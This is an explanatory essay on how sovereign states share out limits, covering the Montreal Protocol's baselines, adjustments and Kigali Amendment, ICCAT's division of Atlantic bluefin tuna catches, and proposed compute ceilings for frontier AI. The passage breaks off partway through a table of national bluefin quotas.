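# Sharing out limits among sovereign states: the Montreal Protocol, regional fisheries bodies and frontier AI

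## Background: shared limits among sovereign states

A shared limit is a ceiling on the combined activity of several states, such as the tonnes of a chemical they make in a year or the tonnes of fish they take from a sea. Because states are sovereign, no higher government or court can set each one's share and penalise those that exceed it, so they have to agree on the limit and keep to it voluntarily. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments also use regional fisheries bodies to set catches of tuna and other fish that cross borders. These bodies have a longer history and a much poorer record. Since about 2023, researchers have also proposed international limits on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), whose leading developers work in rival states, chiefly the United States and China.

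### Why restraint is hard to sustain

Suppose that ten states emit a pollutant that harms all ten. Cutting back costs a state 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten cut back, each gains 10 at a cost of 3 and comes out 7 ahead. But if one state resumes polluting while the other nine continue to cut back, it gains 9 at no cost. Whatever the others do, a state's own restraint costs it 3 and brings it only 1, so it does better by polluting. This problem arises whenever the cost of restraint, *c*, is larger than a state's own benefit from it, *b*, but smaller than the benefit to all *n* states together: *b* < *c* < *nb*.

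Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A free rider is a state that benefits from the others' restraint without limiting itself. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Scott Barrett (1999) described the ozone layer, migratory tuna and the climate as problems of this kind.

Suspicion makes the problem worse in fisheries. Lodge, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Recommended Best Practices for Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, describe two coastal states that share a stock. If one catches less so that the stock can grow, the other may catch more, so the first expects a poor return and does not cut its catch. It may also fear that its neighbour will strip the stock, and decide to strip it first. Before the United States and Canada signed a salmon treaty in 1985, each held back from projects to increase the salmon in its own rivers, for fear that the other's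 boats would take the fish.

Two people in this position could sign a contract that a court would enforce. States can sign a treaty, but according to Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the essential feature of environmental treaties is that no third party can enforce them. A state can also decline to sign. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. A state that has joined a treaty is a party, and one that has not is a non-party.

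Parties can usually leave, too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit clauses of earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found notice periods ranging from three months, in the Biological Weapons Convention, to two years, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Some states have used such clauses in major arms-control treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other parties do not accept that it has left.

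The right to leave a treaty weakens every penalty for breaking its rules. As Barrett points out, a state that gives notice no longer has to comply, so a treaty must put states outside it at a disadvantage before its penalties for members can matter much. Those penalties also tend to hurt the states that impose them. The more a state can gain by cheating, the harsher the punishment must be, which makes the threat less believable. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains.

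Free riding can also occur within a treaty that every state has joined. Governments can get everyone to sign by asking for very little, and then every party does less than would serve them all.

A further difficulty is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. If some states stop making a chemical, factories elsewhere may make more of it. Lodge and colleagues report that tighter fishing rules in one region often send surplus boats to another. Leakage differs from free riding because it can happen without any government deciding on it. Buyers or boats move elsewhere, which reduces the effect of the restrictions.

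A national fisheries agency has a far easier task. It estimates how much fishing the stock can sustain, sets a total catch for the year and issues permits that add up to it. A skipper cannot opt out of the law or withdraw from it on six months' notice, and a court can take the permit away. Iceland brought a whole fishery under national control by extending its claim over the surrounding sea from four miles to 200 between 1958 and 1975. Barrett credits the change with allowing it to keep foreign boats out and manage the fish better. That remedy works only where the resource stays within a boundary that a state can control, which rules out the atmosphere and tuna that cross an ocean.

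### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related industrial chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and damage the ozone layer. According to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol*, this layer shields people and the environment from harmful ultraviolet radiation. The gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a state that stops releasing them protects every country a little but is still exposed to the damage from other states' emissions.

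In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a framework for research, monitoring and sharing information, with no binding controls or targets, according to *Vienna Convention* by Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change. Binding limits followed in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which states signed on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties.

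In 2009 the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol became the first treaties in United Nations history that every state had joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The Protocol now has 198 parties.

Parties have amended the Montreal Protocol several times, and each amendment binds only those that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the limits to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) counts 175 ratifications, which leaves 23 parties to the Protocol not bound by its newest limits.

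### Fisheries and the law of the sea

In a fishery open to everyone, fishers have little reason to leave fish that a competitor could catch. For centuries this did little harm, because sailing boats could not empty an ocean. Steam-powered fishing was already showing that the great sea fisheries could be exhausted when the biologist Thomas Huxley told an exhibition in London in 1883 that they were probably inexhaustible.

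Until the 1970s most of the sea counted as high seas, where anyone could fish. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea confirmed each coastal state's rights over the fish within 200 nautical miles of its shore. A 1975 estimate, which Lodge and colleagues cite, put over 90 per cent of the world's commercial marine catch inside that distance. But many fish cross that line, so a fleet that stays just outside a national zone can undo the restraint of the state within it.

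The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement made regional organisations the main means of managing such stocks. A state that wants to fish a stock managed by one of these organisations must join it or follow its rules. Each organisation must be open to any state with a "real interest" in the fishery, so more states can claim a share without any increase in the number of fish.

There are some 50 regional fisheries bodies, most of which only give advice (Lobach, Petersson and colleagues, *Regional fisheries management organizations and advisory bodies*, 2020). Those that can adopt binding measures, such as catch limits, are called regional fisheries management organisations. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission dates from 1950, its Atlantic counterpart from 1969 and the commission for the western and central Pacific from 2004. Their members decide how much boats may catch and by what methods. The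 tuna alone is worth more than $40 billion a year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025).

Regional fisheries bodies have had disappointing results. In a study covered by Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025), researchers scored 16 of them on 100 questions about their management. The average score was 45.5 out of 100, and on average more than half of the stocks each body managed were overexploited or had collapsed.

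Lodge and colleagues argue that general international law obliges every state to cooperate in conserving fish, whether or not it has joined a regional body. They call it seriously misleading to claim, as some still do, that the old freedom of the high seas allows non-parties to ignore these bodies. They are probably right about the law, but a duty to cooperate does not set how many tonnes each state may catch.

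### Frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it as they go. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training runs on AI chips, which are processors designed to carry out many of these operations at once.

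FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures how fast machines do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of proposals for AI agreements, distinguishes them because limiting one does not limit the other. A slow cluster of chips can reach any total FLOP if it runs long enough.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 300 times as much, which would take 4,800 of these chips a week.

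States sign treaties, but companies currently do most of this training, and they compete with one another within and across borders. Finke estimates that models from the United States, the leading state, are around seven months ahead of those from China, which is second. An agreement would therefore have to hold between the leader and a close rival.

### Three designs for a limit

People speak of "sharing out a limit" as though it were a single operation. There are at least three, and they create different quarrels.

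A *percentage cut* requires each state to reduce its activity by an agreed percentage of its own past level, known as its baseline. A *divided total* is a single figure for all states, which they agree first and then split into national quotas. A *common ceiling* is one limit that applies equally to every actor or project and is not divided among them. In a simple example, three states, A, B and C, have past activity of 100, 60 and 40 units.

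| | Percentage cut | Divided total | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Each state halves its own past level | Total of 100, split by negotiation | No project may exceed 10 |
| State A | 50 | 45 | 10 per project |
| State B | 30 | 30 | 10 per project |
| State C | 20 | 25 | 10 per project |
| Combined total | 100, as a result of the cuts | 100, fixed in advance | 10 times the number of projects |
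| Newcomer with no past | Nothing, without a special rule | A share taken from the others | The same 10 per project |

The Montreal Protocol mainly uses percentage cuts. From 1994, for example, developed states had to limit their annual consumption of the main CFCs to 25 per cent of the 1986 level. Exceptions include a per-capita ceiling for developing countries, which have their own timetable.

Fisheries bodies with binding powers mainly work by setting a total allowable catch, the amount of a stock that all fleets together may take in a period, and dividing it among their members. The OECD's *Quota Allocation in International Fisheries* notes that the split generally follows historical catches. This resembles the Montreal Protocol, since both allow states that did more in the past to do more now. But if the total catch holds, an extra tonne of tuna for one state is a tonne less for another.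 Under the Protocol's percentage cuts, a generous baseline for one party doesn't reduce any other party's quota, but it allows more damage to the ozone layer. Fishing states are therefore likely to fight harder and longer over shares.

Fishing states would also have longer to fight over their shares. Developed states had to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to zero by 1996, apart from agreed essential uses, and at zero all three designs give each state the same limit. Nobody proposes to end fishing, so states will always have to decide how to divide the catch.

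Most AI proposals would set a common ceiling rather than separate allowances for countries such as the United States and China. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which name a level of training compute that no one may exceed, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Strictly speaking, such a ceiling is not a shared limit, because ten projects just below it are as lawful as one.

Setting the same ceiling for every state is attractive because governments need not agree on shares or baselines. The free-rider problem remains, because each state would still gain by exceeding the ceiling while its rivals kept to it. The sacrifices would also be unequal, since the state whose developers had planned the largest training runs would give up the most.

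### Kinds of evidence

Treaty texts establish what states promised and what they may lawfully do to one another, but not how they behaved. Even a good record of compliance proves little by itself. Barrett calls the general record of compliance with international agreements exemplary, but observes that states might sign only what they would gladly have done anyway.

Economists use models to work out which agreements would survive if every state pursued its own interest. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, for instance, uses a simple game played over time to study who joins, who complies and how long an agreement should last. Such a model can show that a device could work under stated assumptions, but data are needed to tell whether it did. One statistical study, which Lodge and colleagues cite, found that the more widely states share a fish stock, the more likely they are to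 overexploit it. That fits the theory well, although widely shared stocks may also differ from others in ways that make them harder to protect.

Physical measurement is the best check on what governments report about themselves. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed a continuing gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists observe in the air. Such a gap shows that something is wrong with the figures but does not by itself identify the state responsible. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties could not agree at the meeting on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. Fish are harder to measure than gases, so estimates of a stock are easier to dispute.

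Past disputes show where a device fails under strain, as when the states that share Norwegian Sea herring disagreed over their shares between 2003 and 2006. These disputes are a biased sample, because undetected cheating does not lead to disputes. Frontier AI has no record of such disputes yet. Finke describes efforts towards an international agreement as still at a very early stage, so the evidence for AI consists of draft treaties and facts about chips, companies and the states that host them.

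## How the Montreal Protocol set national limits

A treaty's text is evidence of what governments would accept, and an earlier draft shows some of the alternatives they rejected. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) organised the negotiations, and its *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) dates from July, two months before the Montreal conference. The drafters put square brackets around wording that states had not yet agreed on.

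| | July draft | Text signed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1986, with 1990 as an option for consumption | 1986 |
| Halons | A freeze, in brackets | A freeze from 1992 |
| Halving of CFCs | Eight or ten years after entry into force | July 1998, nine and a half years after |
| Vote needed to cancel the halving | Two-thirds of parties, with half of global consumption | Two-thirds of parties voting, with two-thirds of all parties' consumption |
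| Who may delay | Any state using less than 0.1 or 0.2 kg a head | Developing countries using less than 0.3 kg a head |
| Length of the delay | Five or ten years | Ten years |

States kept the earlier base year, included halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) and made the halving harder to cancel. They gave developing countries more generous terms than either option in the draft, but limited the concession to those countries.

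### Counting in weighted tonnes

A tonne of one chemical can destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, each substance therefore has an ozone-depleting potential, which measures its effect relative to that of CFC-11. In 1987 states set the figure at 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 3.0 for halon-1211, and agreed to revise these estimates as knowledge improved. Article 3 uses them in two formulas:

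- *Calculated level* = tonnes of each substance × its ozone-depleting potential, added up across a group of substances
- *Consumption* = production + imports − exports, all as calculated levels

Suppose that in 1986 a state made 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113. Its production was (100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140. If it also imported 10 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 30, its consumption was 140 + 10 − 30 = 120. A 50 per cent cut would limit its production to 70 and its consumption to 60.

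The state can decide how to use those limits. It could fill its production limit with 70 tonnes of CFC-12, or with 87.5 tonnes of the less damaging CFC-113. It could not make extra halons in return for fewer CFCs, because halons form a separate group with their own limit.

The Protocol counts a tonne of CFC-12 as consumed even if it is still in a warehouse. Its definition of a controlled substance leaves out chemicals inside manufactured goods, so the gas in an exported refrigerator counts towards the consumption of the country where it was filled. Production excludes amounts that a state destroys by an approved method. The current text also excludes feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals.

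The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) that the Protocol limited production and imports rather than particular uses or emissions. This made the limits much easier to check, because a government can count what a few factories produce and what passes through its ports, but it cannot measure the leak from every refrigerator.

The Protocol limits both production and consumption because a consumption limit alone would let a state's factories go on making any amount for export. A state that made no CFCs would have no obligation under a production limit alone, and its supply would depend on how producers elsewhere divided a shrinking output. The two limits are also compatible, because as long as parties trade only with one another, every export is another party's import and their total consumption equals their total production.

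Subtracting sales to non-parties from the exporter's consumption breaks that equality, because no other party adds them to its own. Since 1993 an exporter has therefore had to count such sales as its own consumption. If the invented state's 30 tonnes of exports went to a non-party, its consumption would be 150 tonnes instead of 120.

### The 1986 baseline and the first cuts

States signed the Protocol in September 1987, after the 1986 base year had ended, so no government could raise its baseline by producing more. A 1990 base year would have given them three years to do so. Each new party had three months to report its production, imports and exports for 1986. These figures could still be unreliable, because parties could submit "best possible estimates" where they had no data.

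The original timetable froze CFC production and consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989. The limit fell to 80 per cent in July 1993 and to 50 per cent in July 1998. For the invented state, that meant a consumption limit of 120, then 96, then 60. The timetable also froze halons from 1992 but required no later cuts.

The halving would happen unless a large majority voted to stop it. A state with doubts couldn't block it by withholding consent and had to find allies who together accounted for two-thirds of the parties' consumption. The Protocol would enter into force only when at least eleven parties had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, so a few early joiners would not have to make cuts alone.

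States also had to accept the limits as a whole, because Article 18 forbids reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from parts of a treaty it joins. Governments had to write any exceptions into the text, where all the others could see and bargain over them.

### Concessions in the text

A state with CFC factories under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987 could add their output to its 1986 baseline. Its national legislation had to have provided for the factories before 1987, and it had to finish them by the end of 1990. The added output could not raise its consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person. The July draft's article on control measures did not include this allowance. The legislation requirement would suit a planned economy, such as that of the Soviet Union, which signed the Protocol.

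Developing countries received the largest concession. Under Article 5, a developing country using less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each limit by ten years if it stayed below that level in the meantime. Its baseline was its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. For example, a country of 50 million people that averaged 9,000 weighted tonnes in those years would have a baseline of 9,000, since 0.3 kilograms per person would come to 15,000.

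This let poorer countries increase their use of CFCs. Many had hardly begun to use them by 1986, so a baseline from that year would have limited them to almost nothing. But the baseline years were still to come when these countries joined, which gave them a reason to use more in the meantime. The per-person ceiling limited how much they could gain by doing so.

Developing countries would also need suppliers while factories elsewhere were closing. The Protocol therefore let producers in developed countries exceed their limits to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing ones. The extra amount was 10 per cent of 1986 production at first and 15 per cent once the halving took effect. The invented state could then make 91 instead of 70, but its consumption limit would stay at 60. The parties later set a separate timetable for this extra production, which ended in 2010 for the main CFCs.

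A party may also transfer part of its production limit to another, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limits. For example, a state with a limit of 70 units could close a plant and transfer 20 to a state with a limit of 40, leaving them with limits of 50 and 60. Under the 1987 text, at least one party to a transfer had to have produced less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986, which ruled out deals between two large producers. The current *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets any party transfer production limits. Consumption limits can be transferred only between developed countries, and only for HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which damage ozone less than CFCs and served as interim replacements for them.

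The European Community wanted to count as one consumer. Article 2 allows the members of an organisation like the Community to meet their consumption limits jointly, so one member can use more if another uses less. The organisation and all its member states must first be parties. When it signed, the Community declared that it assumed all its members would join. Members need to report only their trade with countries outside the organisation, so the treaty's trade figures exclude chemicals that move between members.

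Finally, states can keep using small amounts after the limit reaches zero. The parties can jointly permit production for uses they agree are "essential", or "critical" in the case of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests. Methyl bromide used to fumigate goods in quarantine or before shipment does not count towards the limit. The text puts a ceiling or an end date on most of its other concessions, but not on essential and critical uses. The parties have to decide these amounts themselves, which has led to disputes over methyl bromide.

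The parties were more exact about HCFCs. Developed countries had to phase them out by 2020, but until 2030 they may use up to 0.5 per cent of their baseline each year, only to service older refrigeration, air-conditioning and fire-protection equipment, to make rocket engines and to treat burns with medical aerosols.

### From national limits to company allowances

The Protocol binds governments, but companies make the chemicals, so each government had to pass its limit on to companies. In the United States, the EPA began doing this in December 1987, a year before the Protocol took effect. A rule also called *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) gave firms 30 days to report how much of the listed chemicals they had produced, imported or exported in 1986.

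In 1988 the EPA divided the national limit among firms in proportion to how much of the chemicals each had produced or imported in 1986. It issued production allowances and consumption allowances, to match the Protocol's two limits. A manufacturer used one of each for every weighted kilogram it made, while an importer needed only consumption allowances. Anyone who proved that they had exported the chemicals received consumption allowances back.

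The EPA gives the example of a producer with 20 production allowances and 15 consumption allowances. It can make 15 kilograms before its consumption allowances run out. If it exports 5 of those kilograms, it gets 5 consumption allowances back and can make 5 more. Each firm's accounts thus followed the same formula as the country's. Firms reported every quarter, and unused allowances expired at the end of the period.

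By 1992 the EPA was issuing a separate baseline for each chemical. Four companies held all the production allowances for CFC-12. DuPont had the most, at 64,849 tonnes, or 44 per cent of the total. Under that year's timetable, a firm could make 75 per cent of its baseline in 1993, or about 48,600 tonnes in DuPont's case. The US timetable reduced allowances to zero in 2000.

Firms that had made the most CFCs received the right to keep making the most, just as countries had under the Protocol. A company that wanted to start production would have had to buy allowances from one of these firms. Existing producers therefore had a share of a market that new rivals could not easily enter.

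The EPA also used trading to tighten the limit slightly, by deducting 101 allowances from a firm that sold 100. Trades with other countries raised a harder problem, because a state producing far less than its limit could sell permission it was never going to use. A US firm buying from abroad therefore needed a signed document from the other country's embassy stating that its government had lowered its production limit. The new limit could be no higher than the country's average actual production over the previous three years, minus the amount sold. If a country with a limit of 100 had been making 70 a year and sold 10, its limit fell to 60, so it also lost the 30 it had not been using.

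The US chose its own system, as the Protocol leaves each state free to decide how to meet its limit. The European Community, for instance, gave importers quotas and made them apply for licences. The US system worked as well as it did because there were few producers to watch and the EPA could enforce its rules under US law. The Protocol set the US limit, but it was up to the US government to make DuPont keep to its share.

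### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

The 1987 limits were modest, and by 1989 a scientific assessment had found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. Amendments bind only the parties that ratify them, but Article 2 provides a quicker way to change limits on substances already on the Protocol's lists. The parties can "adjust" the size and timing of the cuts, and the new limits bind every party six months after formal notification, including any that voted against them.

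The parties generally add a new chemical by amendment. At their London meeting in June 1990, they adjusted the limits on the original CFCs and halons to phase out these chemicals by 2000. The EPA records that this adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991. At the same meeting, the parties added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and other CFCs through an amendment, which needed 20 ratifications to take effect.

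The adjustment brought the halving of CFCs forward from 1998 to 1995, according to the text reprinted in a compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency. It kept each party's production and consumption frozen at the 1986 annual rate from July 1991 to December 1992. The limit for that period was written as 150 per cent of the 1986 level because the period lasted 18 months, as the parties moved from years that began in July to calendar years.

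The parties soon brought the end of CFCs in developed countries forward again, from 2000 to 1996. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, but the parties tied it to the London timetable, so their CFC limit reached zero in 2010, fourteen years after that of developed countries. The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

The parties must try to agree on changes by consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. In 1987 this majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the largest consumers could block a change if they acted together. The current rule instead requires that majority to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. This removed the extra weight of large consumers and gave developing countries a collective veto.

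The power to outvote a party probably matters less than the Protocol's text suggests. In July 2026, delegates faced a possible vote on who should sit on one of the Protocol's committees. A meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat records a warning that this would be the first time in the treaty's history that the parties had failed to reach consensus, which implies that every adjustment had passed without a vote. The threat of a vote may have encouraged reluctant states to settle, but it has never been tested whether a large producer would accept a limit it had voted against. Such a state could also withdraw on one year's notice, once four years had passed since its first limits began.

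Because the London adjustment did not need ratification, it bound all parties within nine months. No party could hold back to see what its competitors did.

### Paying the extra costs

In 1987 developed countries promised little money. They agreed to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid. In May 1989 the European Community declared that it would contribute only to administrative costs, and no more than 2.5 per cent of those. A year later, in London, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund.

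Developed countries pay into the Fund according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Article 10 requires the financial mechanism to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying with the Protocol. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on a new production line anyway, and a line that works without CFCs costs $3 million, the incremental cost is $1 million. The parties decide which kinds of cost count as "agreed". An executive committee with balanced membership from developed and developing countries oversees the spending.

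Under Article 5, developing countries accepted limits on condition that others provided this money. The article states that their ability to comply will depend on the funding and on access to technology. A developing country that cannot meet a limit because the help has been inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The other parties then consider the matter at their next meeting and may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then.

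At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier contributions. The Protocol's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed sum is 57 per cent of the lower figure and 41 per cent of the higher. It is also well below the previous budget, agreed in 2023, which IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges* put at just under $1 billion, the largest ever.

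The Secretariat describes the new budget as adequate, but many delegates argued that it did not reflect the real and growing need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The expert estimate supports the delegates. However, the Fund had $335 million unspent, so a lack of contributions can't have been the only thing slowing its work. If developing countries miss limits before 2030, they will be able to cite the gap between the estimate and the budget.

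### The Kigali Amendment: four baselines instead of one

By 2016 the use of HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali to limit them. As with the substances the protocol already controlled, the limits on production and consumption are percentages of a baseline. The parties weight each HFC by its global warming potential instead of its effect on ozone, so the totals are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

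The parties divided countries into four groups, two of developed countries and two of developing countries, each with its own formula and timetable for limiting HFCs. A single base year would have been difficult to agree on because developed countries had used HFCs for years, while many developing countries were still switching from HCFCs and expected to need much more cooling.

| | Developed, group 1 | Developed, group 2 | Developing, group 1 | Developing, group 2 |
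|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average HFC level in | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% in 2019 | 95% in 2020 | 100% in 2024 | 100% in 2028 |
| Later limits | 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 | 65% in 2025, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 | 90% in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 90% in 2032, 80% in 2037, 70% in 2042 |
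| Final limit | 15% in 2036 | 15% in 2036 | 20% in 2045 | 15% in 2047 |

The HCFC share allows for the HFCs that a country will need as it gives up HCFCs. It can also make a limit much looser than its percentage suggests. For example, a country might have averaged 100 units of HFCs in the relevant years and have an HCFC baseline of 40. In developed group 1, its baseline is 100 + (0.15 × 40) = 106, and its limit since 2024 has been about 64. In either developing group, its baseline is 100 + (0.65 × 40) = 126. In developing group 1, it may therefore use 26 per cent more than its recent average, and its 2029 limit, at 90 per cent of the baseline, is still about 113. It does not have to go below 100 until 2035, or until 2042 if it is in developing group 2.

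The baseline years for group 2 run to the end of 2026, so until then each extra tonne those countries use adds to their future quotas.

Unlike the CFC limits, which fell to zero, the HFC limits stop at 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline. A country that used more in its baseline years will therefore keep a larger quota permanently unless the parties adjust the figures. With the numbers above, the final limits would be about 16 for a country in developed group 1 and 25 for one in developing group 1.

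The amendment makes an exception for HFC-23 because factories release it as a by-product of making other chemicals, so a limit on deliberate production would be of little use. Parties must instead ensure that their factories destroy the gas as far as practicable, and must report each factory's emissions every year.

The first results are encouraging. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first limits, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Multilateral Fund has approved initial plans in 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million. The fall among developing countries began in 2023, a year before their first limit took effect. That limit leaves many of them room to grow, so complying with it shows little about how they will respond to real cuts. The earlier fall is more informative because it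 suggests the market was already moving away from HFCs, although a decline of a year or two could have other causes.

The Secretariat also expects the timetable to prevent emissions of more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. This estimate assumes that, without the amendment, HFC use would have grown fast enough to nearly triple emissions from their 2020 level.

One more party had ratified by mid-November 2026, bringing the total to 176 out of 198, according to allAfrica. The 22 that have not ratified include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sudan.

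## How fisheries bodies divide an allowable catch

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages Atlantic bluefin tuna as two stocks, one in the west and one in the east and the Mediterranean, each with its own total allowable catch. In November 2025, members meeting in Seville set the totals and national quotas for 2026 to 2028. Bluefin quotas were not due to change when members met again a year later, according to Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026).

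Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the members in Seville had to fit every national quota inside one total.

### From scientific advice to a total

In 2022 ICCAT adopted a management procedure for bluefin, a pre-agreed formula that turns data on the stock into a total allowable catch. Scientists had tested candidate formulas on computer models of the stock and compared how each balanced the safety of the fish against the size and stability of the catch. According to ICCAT's scientific committee, full stock assessments are no longer needed for yearly catch advice. Members are meant to negotiate the formula once and then accept the catch limits it produces.

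In the east the formula gave 48,403 tonnes, and a version retuned to updated models gave 45,191. Members took the higher figure.

In the west the formula gave 2,568 tonnes, and members adopted 3,081.6, exactly 20 per cent more. They chose that margin because the procedure treats a catch of up to 120 per cent of the formula's figure as normal, a rule cited in the western plan adopted by ICCAT (2025). Anything higher is an "exceptional circumstance" that sends the matter back for review. The scientists had already failed to agree on whether exceptional circumstances existed.

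In a press release, ICCAT (2025) describes both totals as based on the procedure and says the western total rose by 13 per cent. That puts the previous western total at about 2,730 tonnes, which the formula would have cut by about 6 per cent. Agreeing on a formula in advance narrowed the bargaining over the total but did not end it.

### Rival claims to the eastern catch

The new eastern total was 7,833 tonnes larger than the old one, so every member could catch more even if its share fell. Seven members held about 95 per cent of the old total, and the European Union alone held 53 per cent.

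*Resource allocation in transboundary tuna fisheries* (Seto, Galland and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of principle that tuna bodies use to divide fish. The first favours states with a historical connection to the fishery, the second favours states that contribute to managing it, and the third favours states that are disadvantaged or depend heavily on the fish. ICCAT's criteria draw on all three kinds but don't weight them, so each member can cite whichever criteria suit it.

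The European Union (2025) based its case on its fishing history and its contribution to research. It told the other members that ten of its coastal states had fished bluefin throughout the 70 years of recorded statistics, and that it had provided over 80 per cent of research funding since 2008. It also complained that it had already made concessions, as the number of members with quotas had risen from seven in 1999 to twenty for 2026. Its *Draft allocation scheme for bluefin tuna in the Eastern Atlantic* (2025) would have raised most quotas by 19.32 per cent, the same percentage as the total allowable catch. Members that had caught less than half of their quota would have kept their existing tonnage.

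South Korea wanted a published formula that any member could check. The Republic of Korea's *Draft allocation scheme for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean bluefin tuna stock* (2025) first set aside 100 tonnes for two newcomers and then divided the other 7,733 tonnes of the increase:

*A member's increase* = 7,733 × (0.7 × its existing share + 0.3 × its equity weight)

The equity weights favoured coastal states and members with quotas of 1,000 tonnes or less. Morocco, with a quota of 3,700 tonnes, had an existing share of 0.0914 and an equity weight of 0.0339, and would have gained 573 tonnes. The United Kingdom had a quota of 63 tonnes but an equity weight of 0.0903, and would have gained 218. Like the European plan, South Korea's formula would have benefited its proposer, raising South Korea's quota from 221 tonnes to 431.

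Shingo Ota of Japan, who chaired the negotiating panel, tried to combine the claims in a method set out in ICCAT's *Explanatory note on a Draft allocation scheme for the eastern Atlantic* (2025). The method keeps every existing quota as a starting point and gives each newcomer 50 tonnes. It then adds amounts for small quota holders, developing states, coastal states whose waters bluefin enter, members that supply data for the formula, and members with small-scale fisheries. Members that have left much of their quota unused get less of these additions. The method then sets aside a reserve and a research quota and divides the rest in proportion to existing shares, so past allocations count both in the starting point and in the remainder.

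Two members had older grievances. Algeria (2025) had pursued a claim to a lost share since 2010, and asked for an extra 200 tonnes immediately and another 200 in 2028 to settle it. In *Proposed text for modification of paragraph 4 of the Draft Recommendation* (2025), Panama asked for 350 tonnes instead of 50, citing past catches. By then the meeting had two days left and the chair's draft still held about 521 tonnes in reserve.

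### The table they adopted

The new quotas below come from the national fishing plans in ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2* (2026) and exclude tonnage carried over from 2025 or transferred between members. The old quotas come from the South Korean proposal. Percentages are shares of the eastern total.

| Member | 2022–2025, tonnes | Share | 2026–2028, tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
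| European Union | 21,503 | 53.0% | 25,165 | 52.0% |
| Morocco | 3,700 | 9.1% | 4,379 | 9.0% |
| Japan | 3,114 | 7.7% | 3,559 | 7.4% |
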